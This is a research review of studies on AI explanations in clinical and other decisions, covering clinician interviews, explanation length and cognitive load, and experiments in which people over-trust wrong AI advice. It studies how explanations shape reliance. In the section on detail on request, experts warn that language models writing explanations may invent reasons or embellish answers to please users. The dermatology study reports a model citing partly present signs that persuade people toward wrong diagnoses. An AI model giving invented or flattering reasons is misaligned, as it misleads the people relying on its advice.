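In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked when clinicians want an explanation at all. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units in Australia, none of whom had used an AI-driven decision tool. Each person saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early warning system. For each of two patients, the prototype showed two lists of the three main factors behind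 the warning. The lists came from different explanation methods and did not fully agree.

Six of the 14 interviewees said that the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. One nurse saw little need for an explanation when a system assigns a patient to a bed, but more when it diagnoses a pneumonia that staff could confuse with chronic lung disease. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, who would look at them mainly when the AI contradicted their expectations. This would fit the expertise reversal found in teaching experiments. But only two interviewees raised the point, and the supporting quote came from a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues. Only three interviewees had less than ten years of experience.

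Many more people talked about whether an explanation matched their own thinking. Twelve said that a match would build trust, and a neonatal doctor preferred one of the two lists because "it fits with my ground truth". Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them. One of the three, a senior doctor, reported becoming less certain just from seeing information out of context. Such a factor does not fit the doctor's schema for the case, so the doctor has to keep it in mind separately.

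A factor can also be too familiar. A senior nurse pointed out that everyone knows patients who stay longer are at greater risk of complications, so listing the length of stay added little. Ten interviewees wanted explanations they could act on, such as those showing trends in breathing rate or blood pressure. The most useful factor for them would probably connect with what they know without repeating it. Four also said that a plausible explanation could support their view or make them reconsider it.

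An explanation that matches the clinician's understanding of the patient isn't necessarily faithful to the model. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the second method did not list it. A clinician would naturally find the first list more convincing, but the second would have described the model better if the model had relied on other measurements. The interviews could not establish whether it had.

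The disagreement between the lists did not bother most interviewees. Six said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and twelve said they would treat the explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weigh it against everything else they knew. But Rahman and colleagues had chosen cases in which the warning was correct, so nobody had to deal with a convincing explanation of a false alarm. They also expect explanations to matter less once staff have learned to trust a system, but they could not observe this because they interviewed each person only once, about a tool no interviewee had used.

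### Detail on request

Seven of the Australian clinicians asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) reports similar wishes among nursing staff in German home care. The researchers interviewed six of these staff and observed them during their normal shifts, and also interviewed six AI experts. According to the notes on one nurse, staff tolerated more detailed explanations on quiet evening shifts, but "during busy times, users only want the bottom line". If the length a person wants changes with their workload, no fixed length will always suit them.

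Meske and colleagues argue that existing explanation methods often overload people by presenting everything at once, whatever the situation. One AI expert complained that users can change almost nothing in the resulting charts except the colours. Software could try to estimate how much explanation each user wants, but another expert pointed out that an AI does not really know how much its user knows.

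Meske and colleagues propose what they call Explanatory AI, which would use generative AI to explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's own field. One of its features is progressive disclosure, in which people see a short explanation first and open more detail when they want it. The night-shift doctor might first read that the patient's risk is 31 percent, mainly because of lactate and blood pressure. Tapping the sentence would open the chart with all eight bars, and tapping a bar would show the measured value and its time.

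Hiding details until the user opens them can satisfy the wish for both brevity and depth, because the load on working memory depends on what people read, not on how much the software stores. A doctor in a hurry only has to ignore a button, and one who doubts the warning can reach the evidence in two taps. The software doesn't have to estimate how expert or tired its user is.

Jung and colleagues built their ventilator screens this way. The first screen showed the recommendation alongside the system's certainty and any warning about unusual input data, and a second screen showed the other explanations. Both groups liked the first screen, but the nurses doubted they would open the second. Jung and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid putting necessary information only on the second screen. Detail on request helps people who know what they are missing, so a designer still has to decide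 what everyone must see. A faulty measurement is a strong candidate, since few users would think to ask about it.

The short version of an explanation must also be true on its own. Meske and colleagues hold that leaving out secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but still faithful, provided that what remains is true of the model, whereas giving reasons the model did not use is misrepresentation at any length. By this test, a designer may cut a bar chart down to its seven longest bars. A rule fitted afterwards to imitate the model can fail, because its conditions may have played no part in the model's answer, and adding a more detailed second screen would not correct that.

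Meske and colleagues would accept a coarser restatement if it keeps what matters for the decision and the user is told it is approximate. The ventilator physicians had considered such a notice but thought it would demand too much. The AI experts also warned that language models writing explanations may invent reasons or embellish an answer to please the user.

Neither study tested whether providing detail on request improves decisions, because both used interviews and mock-ups. The experiment with sleep scorers did not compare optional explanations with compulsory ones either.

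### Experts who wanted denser charts

Data scientists are experts in models and charts but often not in the subject of the data. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 experts and 11 novices as they explored data on the passengers of the *Titanic*. The data came with a model that predicted who survived and with several kinds of SHAP chart. Participants thought aloud, then answered ten questions about the data and the model.

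Novices preferred the simple bar charts and found the denser displays "cluttered" or "noisy". Experts preferred the denser displays, such as plots of how a prediction changes with a feature and tables comparing altered versions of a passenger's data. One called the bar charts "too simplistic". They wanted to look for patterns themselves and were wary of the single explanation that a simple chart suggests. The experts probably have schemas for such plots that a cardiologist may lack.

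Novices were inclined to trust the charts they found easy. Many used the charts as their only source and did not check them against the data. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and took this to confirm the model's prediction for a single passenger. In fact, women on the *Titanic* survived far more often than men.

Experts made the opposite mistake. They were sceptical of SHAP because they could not see how it calculated its values, and several blamed it for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts had helped reveal these problems. Many also stopped looking at the charts once they felt they understood enough.

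The novices answered 80.9 percent of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2 percent. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to the novices' closer reading of the charts, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance. All participants were between 21 and 30, and the researchers identified the "experts" mainly by a test of AI knowledge. The study shows more clearly that preference is a poor guide to accuracy in both groups.

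### Estimating load from transcripts

Interviews depend on what people notice about their own work. A transcript records what they did, and researchers can analyse it without interrupting them. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks, with up to ten hours and help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers kept the results of 34 people. Prompts averaged 34 words, and the typical reply was 404 words long.

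To estimate load, Lepine and colleagues divided the valuation into subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and had other finance professionals correct the list. They then marked every transcript passage that dealt with one of these subtasks.

The researchers estimated intrinsic load for each subtask rather than for each person. They scored each subtask on seven features, including how much its parts depend on one another and how much evaluation it requires, and added up the scores. Experts rated some of the subtasks, and the researchers used AI to extend the ratings to the rest.

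Lepine and colleagues estimated extraneous load by measuring how badly GPT-4o's replies matched the subtasks the user had raised. If an analyst asks how to project a firm's cash flow and the reply explains how to choose comparable companies, an ordinary measure of topic similarity might rate the reply as relevant, because both belong to valuation. They used a map of financial concepts and the list of subtasks to detect that the reply had moved to a different stage of the work. They estimated a higher load for worse matches, reasoning that the analyst has to use working memory to get back to the original question.

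Financial valuation experts graded each subtask in the final reports on a scale from 0 to 5. After adjustment for how much AI-generated text people had used, an increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a grade about 0.47 to 0.49 points lower. The same increase in intrinsic load was associated with a grade about 0.15 points lower. Using more of the AI's text was associated with grades about 0.32 to 0.35 points higher.

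The link with extraneous load was weaker for people with more experience. The table comes from a second model, which Lepine and colleagues express in standard deviations. It compares people whose years in the profession were one standard deviation below average with people one standard deviation above.

| An increase of one standard deviation in | Goes with a change in | Less experienced | More experienced |
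|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load | Quality, in total | −0.719 | −0.252 |
| Extraneous load | Use of the AI's text | +0.308 | +0.896 |
| Use of the AI's text | Quality | +0.618 | +0.192 |
| Intrinsic load | Quality, in total | −0.067 (not significant) | −0.169 |

The totals for extraneous load combine two opposing links. Among the less experienced, higher load went directly with lower quality (−0.909), but it also went with somewhat more use of the AI's text, which in turn went with better work (0.308 × 0.618, or about +0.190). These add up to −0.719. For the more experienced, the same calculation is −0.424 + 0.172 = −0.252. The people who gained most from each additional piece of AI text were not the ones who used it most when the conversation became confusing.

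The first row fits cognitive load theory, which predicts that experienced people will cope better with a disorganised reply. By the same reasoning, they should also cope better with a complex subtask, but Lepine and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups (last row). People with more years in the profession also received lower grades overall, so years may be a poor measure of skill at this particular job.

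Chatbot replies that switched to a subtask the user had not raised had the strongest link with poor work. After the researchers accounted for this switching, straying into loosely related concepts had no separate link with quality. When users themselves brought up closely related subtasks together, their grades were higher. Lepine and colleagues therefore recommend that chatbots stay on the user's current subtask and offer other topics as sections the user can open. This is another use of detail on request, meant here to leave the choice of topic to the expert.

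Lepine and colleagues stress that all of these load figures are proxies. Nobody asked the participants how hard they were thinking or measured their spare capacity. The estimates correlate moderately with readability formulas, but the researchers have not checked them against the NASA-TLX or a dual-task test. They did directly measure how well the replies matched the questions. A reply that strays from the question may spoil a report by misdirecting the analyst, without overloading anyone.

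The data are also correlational. An analyst who doesn't understand discount rates may ask a muddled question, receive a rambling answer and write a weak section, all because of that gap in knowledge. There is some evidence of this in the transcripts. Disorganised prompts tended to precede disorganised replies, but a disorganised reply had no reliable link with the next prompt once the researchers controlled for the user's earlier prompts. Lepine and colleagues recalculated their results with 86 combinations of settings, and the links between load and quality never changed direction. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but it could still have a common cause. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots that stay on the subject or stray from it.

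### When people ask again

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about finance and health. They recorded whether people repeated or reworded an earlier request and whether they told the chatbot that its answer was confusing, but did not estimate cognitive load. The users were members of the American public who were paid to share their conversations, so the results apply to experts only indirectly.

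Shorter or simpler replies did not consistently lead to fewer signs of difficulty, such as repeated requests and complaints of confusion. In both finance and health, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when replies were of modest length. This advantage shrank as replies grew longer, and in finance it disappeared at about 600 words. Longer replies in finance conversations went with fewer complaints of confusion if each sentence held little content, but with more if the sentences were dense. Large amounts of text went with more confusion even when the words and sentences were short.

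Wang and colleagues call this a "conversational complexity budget", meaning that readers can manage one demanding feature if the others are modest. Cognitive load theory similarly assumes that different demands add up. But the researchers did not measure anyone's capacity, and they offer the budget as an interpretation of the pattern.

The odds of a repeated request also varied with what people were trying to do. They were lower when people looked up a simple fact. In finance, they were about twice as high when people were doing complex research and 1.8 times as high when they were trying to learn about a subject. Some of this may come from the length of the conversation, because longer conversations give people more chances to repeat a request and the published models do not include the number of prompts.

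A repeated request is an ambiguous sign of confusion. People may ask again because they want a second version of an answer they understood, and confused people who give up do not ask again. Wang and colleagues still suggest that a chatbot could treat repetition as a cue to change its approach, for example by breaking the task into parts or asking which part is unclear. For a specialist, this could complement detail on request by offering help to someone who had not thought to open the second screen.

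## Experiments in which the AI's advice is sometimes wrong

Most of the Australian intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, but they saw only correct warnings. An explanation that is easy to understand may help a doctor check the advice, or it may make checking seem unnecessary. If the advice is right, doctors reach the right answer whether or not they check it.

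Overall accuracy can hide the difference between accepting advice and checking it, even when some of the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI system is right about 90 of 100 patients. Doctors who accept all its advice get 90 right. Doctors who check each case might correct six of the ten errors but reject six good recommendations, and so also get 90 right. To see the difference, researchers plant errors among the advice, or choose cases that a real model got wrong, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

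### A short reason for a wrong diagnosis

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and, for each one, divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses according to how likely each seemed. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4 percent of the time, and divided the points again. More accurate answers earned more money. About half of the students saw only the advice. The others also saw reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen, a raised white cell count and tenderness over the appendix. Such an explanation is about as short and familiar as the three-condition rule on the night-shift doctor's screen.

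Over the 3,855 decisions, explanations improved students' diagnoses when the AI's advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.3 percentage points and a loss of 4.6, but its main table shows larger effects. In the table, students who saw explanations gave the correct diagnosis 93.7% of the time instead of 87.4% when the AI was right, and 9.4% instead of 14.3% when it was wrong. The table is probably more reliable, because its gain of 6.3 points and loss of 4.9 fit the overall improvement of about 3.3 points that Khanna and colleagues report, while the abstract's figures would give only about 1.9. By either set of figures, explanations helped overall, but only because the AI was usually right.

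Wrong advice lowered scores most among students whose first diagnosis was correct. Before they saw the advice, they gave the correct diagnosis an average of 79.9 points. Afterwards they gave it 35.7 points if the advice came without reasons and 21.3 if it came with them, so the recommendation alone caused most of the drop. Explanations of correct advice helped students whose first diagnosis was wrong, raising their average from 74.6 to 88.4 points.

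Khanna and colleagues also calculated how reliable each student must have thought the AI was. If a student gives the recommended diagnosis a probability p, and the AI is right with probability a, the student should raise p to

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) / 4)

The division by 4 assumes that the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses. A student who starts at 30 percent and knows that the AI is right 73 percent of the time should move to about 82 percent. A student who moves to 95 percent is treating the AI as if it were right about 92 percent of the time.

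On average, students who saw no explanations treated right advice as 83.9 percent reliable and wrong advice as 75.8 percent reliable. With explanations, the figures were 88.2 and 79.2 percent. Students could therefore tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but explanations raised their trust in both by similar amounts and did not help them tell the two apart any better.

Showing the AI's uncertainty helped students when its advice was wrong, but adding reasons removed most of the benefit. When the AI gave wrong advice as probabilities for several diagnoses, without reasons, students left 18.2 points on the correct one, compared with 10.4 after a single firm recommendation. Adding reasons to the probabilities reduced the 18.2 to 11.6. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and estimate that this would be worth 25 to 40 percent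 more than always showing them. But the AI would still explain its wrong advice whenever its confidence was above the threshold.

The experiment did not measure mental load or vary the length of the reasons, so it can't show that students believed the explanations because they were easy to read.

### Written explanations of skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared types of explanation. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI's help.

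| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Map of the image areas behind the prediction | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. The written explanation looks best in the last column, but whether it is the best choice depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects stayed the same and the AI were right less than about 58 percent of the time, people would do better with the prediction alone.

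The language model cited signs of melanoma that were only partly present more often than it invented features of the image, which it seldom did. In one case, it pointed out that the two halves of an unusual but harmless mole did not match. Someone without medical training could see that this was true and accept the wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, on a harder task. The physicians had to name up to three diagnoses for each image without a list of answers. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5 percent of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Unlike the public, they gained most from seeing the AI's prediction alone. Written explanations did not mislead them as they had misled the public, and physicians benefited from the AI whether its advice was right or wrong.

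Part of this resilience may come from the task. The physicians' accuracy was only 11.5 percent to begin with, so it had little room to fall, while the public's was about 70 percent. Members of the public chose between two options, so anyone who accepted a wrong answer was wrong, but a physician could write down the AI's wrong suggestion and still add the right diagnosis. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, and gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students as a fairer test of the effect of training. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the persuasive effect becomes much weaker with clinical training but does not disappear.

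When the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision.

### Two earlier accounts of overreliance

Before these experiments, researchers had proposed two accounts of why people accept wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent and rarely examine each explanation, and that the mere presence of explanations can improve this impression. They proposed interrupting the habit with "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for measures such as checklists that make a person stop and think.

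"To Trust or to Think" (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used a "forcing" design, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared. When the AI was wrong, people without any AI picked out the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people with a forcing design and 8 percent for people who saw the explanation at once. The forcing designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64 to 48 percent. Over all questions, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of interface.

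People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them a little less on average, although these differences were not significant. The more people liked and trusted an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. People who found the task more difficult tended to do better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. A designer who chose the interface with the best ratings could therefore choose the one that left people most vulnerable to the AI's errors.

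The second account treats overreliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of doing a task, or of checking the AI's answer, against accepting that answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task. Many earlier experiments had found no benefit, perhaps because reading the explanation took about as much effort as the task.

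In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested an exit, and for some people it also highlighted the route. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and no reliable difference in medium-sized mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones.

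Other people saw the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list did not reduce overreliance compared with a suggestion alone. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

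The maze results agree closely with cognitive load theory. The list and the highlighted route contain the same information, but with the list, the reader has to carry each step from the text to the maze. Trainee electricians had the same difficulty when their instructions were separate from the diagram. But the theory is about what people can manage, so it doesn't explain why a bonus changed participants' behaviour. According to the account based on the effort of checking, people who could easily check may still decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

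In Buçinca and colleagues' study, extra work led to better answers. This need not contradict the theory, because their forcing designs did not make the explanation itself harder to read. Having to choose before seeing the AI's advice, or wait for it, gives people a reason to think about the meal, and the theory counts that thinking as work on the content, not as extraneous load. People did not rate the task as more difficult with these designs. The benefit resembles that of desirable difficulties in learning, although the goal here was to make a good decision, not to learn.

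Both accounts can therefore be true. Forcing designs may get people to start checking, and clear explanations make checking easier once they have started. A hospital could ask the doctor for a diagnosis first and then show an explanation that points to the evidence in the patient's record. Neither group of researchers tested whether this combination works better than either measure alone.

### When people have nothing to check against

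Anyone can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but in many real decisions people are unsure of the answer even after reading everything. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion.

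Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. The difficulty was 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all five. When 84 percent agreed, for example, it was 0.2.

Explanations reduced agreement with wrong advice on the easiest biographies. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies people with explanations agreed with the wrong advice slightly more often than people without them. The evidence for this pattern is a trend across 14 biographies (p = 0.039), and comparisons within the easy, medium and hard groups were not significant. At every level of difficulty, people chose the wrong answer more often with AI advice than on their own, whether or not the advice was explained.

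This need not contradict the maze studies, where explanations helped only with the hardest mazes, because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of searching, and a highlighted route reduces it. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and highlighting the word "patients" does not help anyone decide between a physician and a surgeon. The highlights showed why the AI had chosen its answer, but people needed to know whether it was correct. Medical decisions can be hard in both ways. An explanation may help a doctor who has 40 pages of notes to search, but do little for one who has read them all and still cannot decide between two diagnoses.

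The participants were mostly unaware of these effects. When Zhang and colleagues asked them how much they had thought about the AI's suggestion, their answers did not vary reliably with difficulty or explanations. This is a reason to be cautious when clinicians say in interviews how they would use an explanation.

### Correct advice with the wrong reasons

An AI system can also give the right answer with a wrong explanation. The reader may then make the right decision but learn something false. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people with no special training to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. They practised on 12 images, with or without help, and then classified six more on their own. In one group, GPT-4o's correct answers came with explanations that described features of a different style.

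| Help during practice | Correct afterwards, on their own | Rated mental load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 35.4% |
| AI's answer | 65.4% | 28.8% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| AI's answer and a wrong explanation | 63.3% | 33.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations did about nine points worse afterwards than people who had seen correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value after correction was 0.085, above the usual 0.05 threshold. When people described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations also did worse than those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046).

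The higher load rating for wrong explanations is consistent with people struggling to match the text to the building, but it may simply reflect how hard they found the task. People rated their load at the end of the study, and those who had practised without the AI's help gave the highest rating.

These results partly support the physicians who worried that junior colleagues would learn false rules from the ventilator software. People who received wrong explanations still learned more than people who practised alone, probably because the correct answers taught them something. In a hospital, though, a trainee who keeps getting right answers from the software has little reason to question the rules that come with them.

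### Do experts resist?

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) compared 83 experts and 53 non-experts in bird identification, using a test to classify them. Each person identified 12 birds, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own. The AI was right about only six of the 12, and its explanations, which were either text or similar pictures, did not always fit its answers.

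Experts who started with the right answer were more likely than non-experts to keep it when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely to switch to its answer if its explanation was also correct. The quality of the explanation made less difference to experts. Words such as "definitely" or "might be" had no significant effect on either group.

With the AI's help, experts who saw text explanations improved from about 48 to 57 percent, better than the AI's 50 percent. Non-experts gained far more, rising from about 6 to 46 percent, but did no better than the AI. The experts knew enough to accept some suggestions and reject others.

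Resisting advice is not always a sign of good judgement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether tutors' praise for students was effective. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the tutors gave the wrong answer in about 70 percent of cases, averaged over the four versions with AI, and the public in about 80 percent. Without AI, both groups were wrong on about half of these questions. (The averages in the paper, 66 and 74 percent, include the version without AI.)

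The tutors also rejected more of the correct advice, so over all questions they were right slightly less often than the public (71 percent against 75). When working without AI, they did no better than the public, and their average age was 22, so they may not have had much relevant expertise.

Written reasons increased overreliance in both groups, but highlighting the relevant words did not. People who received either kind of explanation took about twice as long as those who saw only the AI's answer but were not significantly more accurate, so they evidently did not use the extra time to check the answer.

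Few experiments of this kind have included doctors. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills gave 11 physicians and 10 medical students X-rays of children's broken forearms, along with AI advice that contained deliberate errors. One system recommended a diagnosis and defended it, and the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas. The researchers suspect that only the students relied too much on the second system, but the experiment was small and none of the differences between the groups was significant. They also cite an earlier review that found both experts and novices tend to follow automated advice too readily, novices more so.

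The general practitioners in the lung experiment slowed down when the AI was less reliable, so doctors can become more careful. But they had reason to doubt the system because it had made a series of mistakes. A doctor who sees a single wrong recommendation can judge it only by its content.

Experts' schemas therefore seem to give some protection, mainly when the advice or its reasons conflict with what they know. No experiment here tested practising specialists on short and detailed explanations of the same wrong advice, so it remains unclear how well they resist a simple explanation that looks right. Such an explanation may fit an expert's schema perfectly. Suppose the night-shift doctor reads that a patient has sepsis because lactate is high and blood pressure is low, when the patient is bleeding internally, which can cause both. Both findings are true and familiar, and the doctor immediately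 recognises them as "shock". A falling haemoglobin level might reveal the mistake, and a fuller explanation could have shown it as evidence against sepsis. If a designer has removed it to keep the explanation short, the doctor has to think of looking for it.
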